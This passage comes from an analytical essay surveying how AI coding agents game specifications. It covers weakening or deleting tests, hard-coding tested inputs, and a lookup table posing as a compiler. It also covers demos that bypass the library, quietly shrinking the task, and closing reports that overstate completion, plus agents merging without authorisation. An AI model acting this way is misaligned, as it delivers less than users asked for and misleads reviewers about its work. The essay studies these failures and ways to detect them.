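The gap between the columns suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and how. The 1.9% is also a poor estimate of test weakening. It includes agents that merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed another agent's approval, as well as some that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did. It also probably misses most of the edits in the catalogue above, because widening a tolerance and adding a sensible comment is neither blatant nor, by itself, very consequential.

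The agent described earlier, which deleted a test and reported it as converted, was removing a feature called auto-commit and updating the tests to match. It reasoned that "most of the core functionality remains intact". A reviewer who saw only the deletion could easily have assumed that the test was for auto-commit.

### Why one test edit is weak evidence

Agents often edit tests, and they should. Hora and Robbes found test changes in 23% of agents' commits, compared with 13% of other commits. In Dipongkor's sample, 49.6% of the pull requests that changed the program also changed its tests. A reviewer who treats every test edit as suspicious will therefore mostly be looking at legitimate edits.

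Suppose that 20 runs in 1,000 game the specification by weakening tests, a rate close to Transluce's 2%. All 20 edit tests, but so do 49.6% of the 980 honest runs, or about 486. Of the 506 runs that edit a test, 20 are gaming, or about 4%. Knowing that the agent edited a test therefore only doubles the probability that it is gaming, from 2% to about 4%.

A narrower signal is more informative. If only 5% of honest runs loosen an assertion that the agent's own code has just failed, 49 honest runs do so and the probability rises to 29%. If only 0.5% do, it rises to 80%. No one seems to have measured how often honest runs do this, so it is unclear how much weight even a suspicious-looking edit deserves. Rerunning the original tests on the finished code, or comparing how many planted faults the old and new suites catch, avoids the need to judge the agent's reasons.

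### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the ambiguity by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the specification. Some tasks contain one wrong expected value, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. Others require two different results for the same input. The agent has instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any run that passes must have cheated.

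The rates from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. When the tests contained one wrong value, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real software projects, but on 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which asks for short programs. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. Making the test files read-only prevented these edits but not other kinds of cheating. Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, so some of the cheating probably happened because the agent had no acceptable way to give up. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

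Newer models differ widely. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. The figures for the older Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Two studies from 2026 used the original ImpossibleBench. Bobadilla and colleagues tested two open models, and Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three recent Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks:

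| Model | Runs that cheated | Cheating runs that changed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18 of 197 (9.1%) | 13 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31 of 203 (15.3%) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 0 |

The two studies used different prompts and tools, so small differences between their rates mean little. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the reward-hacking problem that users had reported. Sonnet 5.5's result still counts against that conclusion.

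Other recent figures measure different conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports successful cheating in about 0.06% of training runs on a large family of coding tasks, down from between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. This figure counts runs in which the model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task, so it excludes weakened tests. By contrast, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated more than any other public model evaluated by METR, an independent testing organisation. It exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, which are also blatant acts.

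Even on impossible tasks, an agent can have a true reason for its edit. In three of Bobadilla and colleagues' runs, the agent changed a test and gave a reason that only described the fault, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The benchmark contained deliberately planted errors of this kind, but the agent should have reported the test and left it unchanged. In four other tasks where an agent changed the tests, the benchmark's own file was too broken to run, so the researchers accepted that the change might have been a repair.

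The Claude models in Ghosh's study could edit the tests, but in every run where they cheated, they left the tests unchanged and wrote code to fit the faulty assertion. Comparing the test files before and after would not have revealed the cheating.

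## How do special cases come to stand in for a working program?

An agent can fit a program to its tests without changing the tests, by writing code for the specific inputs they use instead of implementing a general rule. Code that handles one input separately from the rule is a special case. Most useful programs contain some special cases, so a reviewer can't reject code just for having them.

### From a public holiday to a lookup table

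In this invented example, the invoicing library has to work out payment dates. An invoice falls due 30 days after issue, or on the next working day if that date is a weekend or a public holiday. The agent's first version handles weekends. Two tests fail, and the agent adds a branch for each:

```python
due = issued + timedelta(days=30)
if due == date(2026, 11, 26):      # Thanksgiving
    due = date(2026, 11, 27)
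if due == date(2026, 12, 25):      # Christmas
    due = date(2026, 12, 28)
if due.weekday() >= 5:             # weekend
    due += timedelta(days=7 - due.weekday())
```

The weekend branch works in any year. The two holiday branches have accurate comments and give correct dates, but they miss New Year's Day 2027, a Friday, so an invoice due that day stays due on the holiday. A general fix would be to check a calendar of public holidays. If the agent instead keeps adding a branch for every failing test, it ends up with a table of tested dates and their answers, and could then delete the calculation without failing a test.

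The early branches look like ordinary debugging because the agent writes each one in response to a failed test. Some programmers recommend starting this way. O'Reilly's *Green Bar Patterns*, a chapter from a well-known book on writing tests before code, advises returning a constant to get a test passing, then gradually replacing it with an expression that uses variables. In its example, the first version always returns "1 run, 0 failed", and the next fills in the real number of runs. QWAN's *TDD Heuristics* (2021) calls the first move "cheating" and suggests generalising once there are at least two examples. By that advice, the agent should have added a holiday calendar when it reached Christmas, its second example. A reviewer who approves the Thanksgiving branch can't know whether the agent will generalise later.

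*TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, includes a simple check for branches that match the exact test inputs. The check changes an input slightly and tests whether the answer is still right. The weekend branch passes with any date, but the Thanksgiving branch fails when the year changes. The audit instructions also mention a suspicious sequence, several failed test runs followed by a sudden, minimal special case, but treat it only as supporting evidence. That seems right, since honest debugging often produces the same sequence.

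A legitimate solution can also look like a set of special cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark for reward hacking on short programming problems, reproduces a solution with a long chain of branches for values such as 33.4 and 929.0, all taken from the tests. The language model judging the solutions flagged it. The researchers overruled the model because the program had already calculated the right answer and the branches only set the number of decimal places, which the tests fixed arbitrarily.

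### Coding to a failing test

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured what happens when a model revises its code until a visible test passes. For each of 449 bug reports from real Python projects, one automated system wrote a fix and another wrote the visible test from the report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first fix passed the visible test in 229 cases, but 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the project's own tests, which were hidden from the model. In the other 220 cases, the model could revise the fix or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more fixes that passed the visible test, but 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests.

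The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 220 cases were probably harder to begin with and some of the visible tests may have been wrong. The models are also old. Still, concealing the visible test and reporting only whether it passed did not help, since 13 of the 18 fixes that passed this way failed the hidden tests.

One of the cases came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON data with single quotes where JSON requires double quotes. The revised fix converted the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder for an empty field. A reviewer could easily have taken this error handling for ordinary care. The fix passed the visible test, which used one simple value, but the hidden tests included a value that JSON cannot represent, which the page was supposed to show unchanged. With the revised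 fix, an administrator would have seen a field that looked empty but held data.

Over a longer project, such fixes can accumulate. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. Redundancy and the concentration of complexity increased faster in the agents' code than in a sample of human-maintained Python projects. Better instructions improved the initial quality but didn't stop the decline. The study did not count special cases, so it is only indirect evidence that they accumulate.

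### Features that work only alone

A program can also fit its tests too closely without a single suspicious branch. Suppose an agent is building a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for this purpose. One visible test joins two tables, another groups rows, and a third filters the groups. The agent writes a separate handler for each operation, and every test passes. Then a user asks which departments have more than ten employees:

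```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The join brings in the department names, but the grouping code looks for columns only in the original table, so it can't find them. The handlers have no shared record of which columns exist at each stage. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature isolation. One SQL database in the study passed all of its visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. As in other cases, the parts are harmless alone and fail in combination, but here they fail because of code the agent never wrote.

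### The SpecBench experiment

Zhao and colleagues designed 30 programming tasks to expose such failures. The smallest is a parser for JSON, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite, averaging 59 tests, that checks features one at a time. The held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, combines those features in the way a user would. The specification warns the agent that users will do this, and the reference solution passes both suites. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

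Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

For the SQL database above, Δ is 100 − 35 = 65 percentage points.

The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they ran with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for an improved version and used the visible tests to guide the search. Nearly all agents got almost perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible scores were on average 43 to 48 points higher than its held-out scores under each of the three search strategies tested.

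Larger tasks tended to produce larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (28 in the abstract). That trend adds up to about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

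The long tasks also differ from the short ones in visible tests per line and in programming language, and the benchmark can't separate these effects from the effect of a long run itself. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one for every 96 lines, while the long ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one for every 844. On long tasks, the visible tests are therefore a much weaker proxy for a working program. Most of the short tasks are in Python, while the long ones are all in C or Go.

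Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the gap in the worst runs often widened. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later attempts tend to add fixes for individual features without improving the structure those features share. In an earlier version of their study, they found a steeper trend on 43 tasks where the agent had to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code. The agent could measure the code's speed in isolation, while the hidden measure was the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks where only the visible measure improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of those cases may not be gaming, because speeding up one component does little if something else is the bottleneck.

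Further search can replace a better program with a worse one. In one task, Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

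### Gaming or lack of skill?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because an honest and complete program would pass both suites. But an honest programmer of limited ability would also pass the simple tests and fail the harder ones. Their results fit that explanation well. Models that did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had larger gaps, although their scores on the visible tests nearly matched those of the stronger models. The researchers attribute this partly to the stronger models' greater skill at working out the abstractions a task needs. They also say that feature isolation is not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare.

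Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap should shrink if an agent can make the features work together but had no test prompting it to. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that suite has only 11 held-out tests, so this is a difference of about three tests. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Lack of skill is the more natural explanation for those tasks, since the agents now had tests for what they were getting wrong.

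In the same study, a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human guidance passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the failures came from programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The compiler passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined features. The developers had relied on a large test suite that contained only valid programs. The compiler probably accepts invalid programs because no test in that suite required it to reject them. Neither cheating nor inability explains the gap very well.

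Most of the SpecBench gap therefore probably comes from a mixture of limited skill and requirements that no visible test covered. But limited skill can't explain the lookup table's score of zero, because the same agent had already written a compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests. If specification gaming is defined by its effect, all of these programs qualify, but the remedy depends on the cause. More capable models should shrink the part of the gap caused by limited skill. The main models in the study, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are several releases old, so a rerun with current ones would show how large that part was.

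### A demo in place of a library

A more direct way to control for skill is to give the same agents the same task and vary only their access to the tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) did this in *Building to the Test* with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent had to take an interactive data table that Microsoft had written for the web framework React and rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The instructions specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos".

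The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. A library has no web page of its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that displays the table. The original React version passes all 222. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them as often as it liked and was advised to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it could also run them, but without that advice and with somewhat looser instructions overall. When the agent ran the tests, it saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never the test's code. Each model did three runs per condition, for a total of 18 runs.

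The researchers also checked whether the demo in each run used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. They counted a function as bypassed if the demo did the work itself.

| Access to the tests | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: functions bypassed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: functions bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 0 of 12 | 148–173 | 0 of 12 |
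| With advice | 222 in all three runs | 0 of 12 | 161, 221, 222 | 6 of 12 |
| Without advice | 222 in all three runs | 4 of 12 | 221, 221, 222 | 10 of 12 |

GPT-5.5 scored 161 in a run where the agent never used the tests. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222 whether or not the demo used the library, so the score alone couldn't show which demos used it. The library had no working code for 8 of the 20 bypassed functions. It fully implemented the other 12, but the demo never called those implementations.

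Ma and colleagues confirmed those 12 with an ablation, replacing the library's code for a function with code that does nothing and rerunning that function's tests. Disabling any of the 12 unused implementations made no difference to the results. Tests did fail when they disabled each of the three implementations that the demos used, which served as controls. Two of the runs, for example, had scored 222 overall and passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, the Opus 4.7 run passed only 17 of those tests, while the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29 because its demo had its own copy of the code.

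The agents' closing reports would have misled a user. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet the agent listed "standalone table primitives" as implemented. In another, the agent planned early to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and later reported a complete component library, although selection, sorting and resizing existed only in the demo. No human reviewed the steps of these runs, but many of the steps would have been easy to approve. Adding sorting code to a demo after a sorting test fails is normal, and the problem becomes visible only when someone asks what the library is for.

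Ma and colleagues decline to call this cheating because a correct library would pass every test and the agents, which couldn't read the test code, had no leaked answers to exploit. For the same reason, they distinguish it from reward hacking, which they associate with a flawed or leaky proxy. Their point about the tests is reasonable, but the agents still scored almost perfectly on the proxy without delivering what the instructions asked for, which makes these runs specification gaming in the sense used here. The single-file run might even count as cheating under UK AISI's narrower definition, since the instructions explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo.

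Lack of skill explains less here than in SpecBench. Without the tests, both models built real but incomplete libraries. The zeros in the first row of the table make those agents look slightly better than they were, because they delivered no demos and the researchers wrote demos that called the library. With the tests, Opus 4.7 passed all 222 through a working library in four of its six runs, so it could do the task as requested. GPT-5.5 never did, and putting the code in the demo may have been the only way it found to pass every test. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knew what they were doing. The plan to build only what the tests observe points to a lapse of integrity, but the confident closing reports suggest that the agents may not have noticed the gap. The study covers only two models and one task, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

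Agents sometimes make a similar substitution when they install software. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), some tests passed only because the agent had written its own replacement for a missing component. Instructions not to do this made it less common but did not stop it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted.

### Which hidden tests reveal the problem

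SpecBench relies entirely on held-out tests to measure gaming, but Gabor and colleagues found that such tests added very little to what a language model could find by reading the finished program. They gave three coding agents 154 difficult problems from LiveCodeBench and held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking, such as answers written into the code, and three were shortcuts that worked for only some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and held-out test. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged one honest solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. But there were only 12 confirmed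 cases, and the researchers mostly examined solutions that an automated check had already flagged, so the judge may have missed others.

The two studies disagree mainly because their held-out tests were built differently. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests. Such tests catch a program that has memorised answers, because it has no answer for a new input. They are much less likely to catch a shortcut that is usually right. A program that is correct on 90% of inputs passes ten random tests about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Tests drawn this way would also miss feature isolation, since a database that can do joins and grouping only separately will pass any number of further tests that check one operation at a time. SpecBench's held-out tests catch it because they combine the operations.

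The programs also differ in size. A LiveCodeBench solution is one short file, so a model can read all of it and easily spot an answer written into it. A SpecBench program can run to tens of thousands of lines, and feature isolation may leave no suspicious line to find. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large codebases. Nobody seems to have compared a judge with held-out tests on SpecBench.

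Tests that combine features are harder than the visible tests, so an honest but limited agent will fail them too. Holding back some single-feature tests as well as some combined ones would help separate the causes. A program that fails the held-back single-feature tests has probably been fitted to the visible ones. If it passes those and fails only the combined tests, the agent may have lacked either the skill to connect the features or a reason to try.

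## How does the task shrink while the agent works on it?

Scope reduction occurs when an agent drops, narrows or postpones some of the user's requirements. The agent can leave the tests alone and write sound general code, yet still deliver less than the user asked for. The tests reveal this only if they cover the missing part, and in the invoicing run no test covered the historic exchange rates.

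### Six ways to do less

In this invented example, a user asks for a feature that lets customers download all of their invoices as PDFs, in their own language, within ten seconds. The agent could fall short in any of these ways:

| Form | What the agent does | The reason it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting a requirement | Includes only the invoices on the current page | "All" could mean all the invoices the customer is looking at |
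| Assuming a case will not arise | Handles only customers who have chosen a language | Every customer in the test data has chosen one |
| Accepting a weaker version | Translates the headings but leaves the item descriptions in English | Customers can find their way around with the headings |
| Trading one requirement against another | Stops after the 200 most recent invoices | A longer download would take more than ten seconds |
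| Leaving a stub | Writes a function for cancelled invoices that returns an empty list | Other code needs something to call until the real function exists |
| Moving work to "later" | Lists Arabic and Hebrew as follow-up work | Text that runs from right to left needs a different page layout |

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) classes work as incomplete if the agent leaves a function with an empty body or one that only raises a "not implemented" error. A text search finds most of these stubs, but it would miss the one in the table, because an empty list is also the right answer for a customer with no cancelled invoices. Postponed work is visible if the agent lists it, but the other four forms leave code that looks finished.

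*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a weaker version. An agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the list loaded more only when the user clicked a button.

An agent can also stop early without weighing any requirement. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, the most text it could work with at once. Anthropic addressed this by having the harness reset the context during the run.

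### When the plan replaces the request

On long tasks, agents often write a plan and tick off its entries as they go. If the agent also edits the plan, it ends up checking its work against a smaller task. The entry for the download feature might change like this:

| Step | Entry in the plan | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All invoices, in the customer's language | Copied from the request |
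| 27 | All invoices, in English, French or German | The library already has templates for these languages |
| 46 | All invoices except cancelled ones, in English, French or German | Cancelled invoices are in a separate archive |
| 63 | All invoices except cancelled ones, in English | The French and German templates fail on long item names |

The agent then builds what the last entry describes, tests it and ticks it off. A reviewer who compares the work with the plan will find it complete. The same problem arose with the performance limit that rose by a tenth at a time, but it is harder to fix here because there is no formula for how much an entry differs from the original request.

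*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes goal drift as hard to detect because it emerges gradually from locally plausible actions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes how a coding agent's working goal can move, over hundreds of edits, from the specification toward passing the next test. It recommends restating the goal every 20 to 50 steps, but its argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Restating the goal would help only if the restated text were the original request, because repeating an edited plan would reinforce the reduced version of the task.

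A safer approach is to fix the requirements before work starts. Anthropic did this in an early experiment, where one agent broke a product specification into a task list and another worked through it one feature at a time. According to ZenML's summary, each feature had test steps and a pass/fail status to keep the agent from declaring the project finished too early. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, a separate agent derives the acceptance criteria from the specification before building begins. A requirement ledger, described later with the other measurements of the whole run, applies the same idea to reviewing.

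### Specification satisficing

The closest study of how an agent comes to accept less is the work on specification satisficing by Wang and Zhang. They took the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for choosing an option that seems good enough. Their full definition compares two sets of premises. *D* is what the task description states. *B* is what the agent believes when it commits to a design, including any conclusions it has drawn along the way. An agent satisfices on a requirement when three conditions hold:

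1. It considers a design that meets the requirement, given *D*.
2. It commits to another design it has considered, which does not meet the requirement, given *D*.
3. It accepts that second design, because the design does meet the requirement given *B*.

The premises that are in *B* but don't follow from *D* are the agent's reason.

The cattrs task, in which the agent had to repair failed fields while preserving good ones, shows how such a premise gets in. In this simplified version, field `a` converted correctly, fields `b` and `c` failed, and the `refine` method receives new data for `a` and `b`:

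```python
original = {"a": 1, "b": "?", "c": "?"}
refine({"a": 9, "b": 2})
```

| Design | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the new data only to failed fields | 1 | 2 | Still failed, original error message lost |
| Merge the new data into the whole original input | 9 | 2 | Still failed, original error message kept |
| Keep the original input, but apply new data only to its failed fields | 1 | 2 | Still failed, original error message kept |

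The agent switched from the first design to the second because it wanted to keep the error message for `c`, which the task didn't ask for. It decided that "preserving" a field meant only that the field would still be in the result. With that interpretation in *B*, the second design was acceptable. When the researchers made the agent reconsider, it found a third design that passed all 69 tests, including the two that the second had failed. The agent therefore didn't have to give up part of the requirement to keep the error message.

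### Why ordinary self-review fails

An agent that reviews its own plan judges each choice by the premises that led to it. If it has decided that "preserving" fields allows overwriting them, it will conclude that the merged design preserves them. Checking the requirements one at a time doesn't help if the agent interprets each one as it did before.

Wang and Zhang compared three existing self-correction methods on DeepSWE, using GPT-5.6-Luna and averaging four runs of each. DeCRIM, which splits the task into requirements and checks each one, passed 44.25% of tasks, the same as the agent with no intervention. Self-Refine, which repeats rounds of feedback and revision, passed 46.24%. ProgCo, in which the model writes a program to verify its own work, also passed 46.24%. An agent that has misread a requirement would probably repeat the misreading in its verification program.

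### Asking for advice instead of mistakes

Their own method, SatisFix, is the adviser exercise described earlier. Just before the agent writes code, it receives a message that appears to come from the task's maintainers, who say they may revise the description and want its advice. Being asked for advice gives the agent a reason to mention choices it would not report as a developer because it sees nothing wrong with them. In the cattrs task, the agent reported that its design violated a strict reading of the requirement and described the choice as "a judgment call".

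The next message tells the agent that the maintainers did not send the first one and that the task hasn't changed. It asks the agent to list the alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the description. The agent then carries out the checks, settles each choice and finishes the task. Wang and Zhang did not measure whether the false framing affects how the agent treats later messages.

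SatisFix raised the average pass rate with GPT-5.6-Luna from 44.25% to 50.22%. That gain is about three standard errors, based on the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate rose from 53.32% to 57.08% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42.26% to 47.79% with Qwen3.8-27B. With GPT-5.6-Luna, SatisFix cost $0.90 per task, compared with $0.64 for the plain agent and $2.02 for Self-Refine.

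The adviser role seems to matter most. When the agent was asked for the same information directly, without the role, its pass rate was 43.4%, the same as the plain agent's in its first run. With the role but without the recheck, the pass rate was 47.8%, compared with 49.6% for the full method. Stating the choices may therefore be enough to make the agent revise some of them. Two single runs could easily differ by 4 percentage points by chance, so the ablation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

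The agents' reports also show which reasons they gave:

| Reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some of the cases it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 227 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the 113 tasks. On those tasks, SatisFix passed 55.7% and the plain agent 47.1%. On the other 52, the rates were almost equal, at 42.3% and 40.9%, as one would expect if the gain came from reopening these choices. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SatisFix also helped on tasks with one or two reported choices, but on the 36 tasks with three or more, it passed 44.4% and the plain agent 54.2%. Wang and Zhang suggest that the plans for those tasks may have depended on too many such choices for the agent to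 reconsider all at once.

The totals don't measure how often agents break requirements. They include choices the agent was still unsure about. Two language models labelled the choices, and one of the researchers resolved only their disagreements. The labels describe what the agent reported before coding, so they don't show whether the finished code met the requirement.

### How often long tasks fall short

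Two recent benchmarks give a rough idea of how much scope reduction contributes to failure on long tasks. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 agents 100 tasks taken from written proposals to change large open-source systems, such as the Python interpreter. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the developers' changes average about 5,500 lines. The two best agents, both running Claude Opus 5, each completed 14% of the tasks.

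To explain the failures, the researchers applied automatic rules to the logs and had GPT-5.6 Luna judge how well each agent had understood and planned the task. They didn't tell the judge whether the attempt had succeeded. Under its instructions, an agent has reduced the scope if it decides to submit a subset, stubs or a "minimal" version, however well it tests that version. Saying "first" or "start with X" counts as ordinary sequencing if the agent goes on to do the rest. The judge may excuse a decision to reduce the scope only if later steps show that the agent reversed it and finished the work, and may not accept "reasonable given time/constraints" as an excuse.

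Peng and colleagues count each failed task as one unit and divide it among the causes they found. Averaged over all the agents, about 4% of the total comes from misjudged scope (doing too much or too little), about 6% from plans that could not meet the requirements, and about a third from missing some of the code that needed to change. For every agent, less than 1% comes from abandoning a sound plan without justification. So when an agent reduced the task, it usually did so in the plan itself.

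These shares probably understate scope reduction. An agent that decides to build half a feature will also leave some of the necessary files untouched, and the rules then count missing code as another cause. If the analysis finds four causes with equal confidence, misjudged scope gets only a quarter of the weight for that failure. But three agents' completion rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points when the researchers gave them a list of the files and interfaces involved, so many failures must have come from not knowing where to work.

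*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) evaluates only the finished product, so the order of the work doesn't affect the result. In ten of its tasks, a coding agent had to add features to an existing AI agent, such as OpenHands. The researchers froze each submission and ran it on six held-out cases. Only 33 of the 50 runs delivered anything, and in 28 of those, some of the requested capabilities were missing, never called or only partly working. One submission, for an agent called OpenWiki, left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every held-out case and still reported its run as complete.

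That is 85% of the submissions, but the figure doesn't distinguish between deciding to do less and trying to do everything but failing. In eight of the ten runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent had received feedback during development about a requirement that its final version still violated. But nine of the ten runs had used all five submissions, so these agents may have run out of attempts. Neither benchmark reports how often agents knowingly settled for doing less than the task required.

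### Narrow readings of ambiguous requests

Most requests leave out some details, and an agent that asked about every one would be of little use. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of incomplete client requirements, tells the agent to fill in unspecified details with a reasonable implementation that fits the known requirements. Before delivery, the agent must check its work and identify anything unfinished.

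If the wording and evident purpose of a request allow two readings, both meet the specification, and choosing the easier one isn't gaming. The user who wanted invoice downloads didn't specify the order of the files, so any sensible order will do. But a customer who needs the invoices for a tax return also needs the ones on the second page, so the purpose rules out a narrower reading of "all" even if the wording allows it.

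*Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by coding agents, uses a stricter standard and counts any deviation from the user's original requirements as specification drift. That is easier to apply, but it also counts deviations the user would have wanted. For example, if no program could produce a customer's 50,000 invoices in ten seconds, the agent has to give up something, and delivering all of them slowly is probably better than delivering 200 on time.

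The cattrs case is a closer call than the failed tests suggest. A user who supplies a new value for `a` may well want the library to use it, and the description doesn't explicitly forbid that. But the stricter reading is better, because the description contrasts the fields to fix with the fields to preserve, and the agent itself recognised that its design violated a strict reading. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the agent would have read the request the same way if both versions had been equally easy to build.

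### What disclosure changes

If the agent says in its closing report that the download leaves out cancelled invoices, the user can accept the smaller feature, ask for the rest or reject the work. If the user accepts it, the smaller feature becomes the specification, because the user is entitled to change the request. If the agent says nothing, the user will take the passing tests as evidence that cancelled invoices are included. Disclosure doesn't excuse an agent that could have built the missing part, and it has no effect where only a test suite grades the work.

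When agents admit that work is incomplete, they seem to be telling the truth. Wang and colleagues compared 61 closing reports from their other tasks with the records of the runs. They found false statements in 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and in none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. However, they looked only for false statements, so a report that admitted one gap and left out three others would have passed.

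Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. Transluce's figure of 1.8% is much lower, but it covers only severe overselling. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, the agent wrote "All changes are in place" after adding a dropdown menu to one form, although the page's own controls still used text boxes.

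A disclosure also has to contain enough detail to act on. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model answered 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. The model scored 92.7% with the full record of the run and 52.0% with only the agent's reports. Most of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned but didn't explain sufficiently. The score didn't measurably change when a bare mention of an event was added to a report. Adding evidence from the run raised the score by 19 percentage points over a bare mention, though the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence.

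In the invoicing run, "historic rates are follow-up work" is a bare mention of this kind. The user needs to know that the library will convert a two-year-old invoice at the exchange rate from the day of the run.

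## Which of these patterns do step-by-step reviewers approve?

No published study appears to measure how often reviewers approve the individual steps of a run that gradually games its specification. Such a study would show reviewers the edits from runs like the invoicing example, one at a time, and count the approvals. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that step-level checks would pass such runs even if every check were perfectly accurate, but they support this with worked examples from insurance and purchasing rather than approval data.

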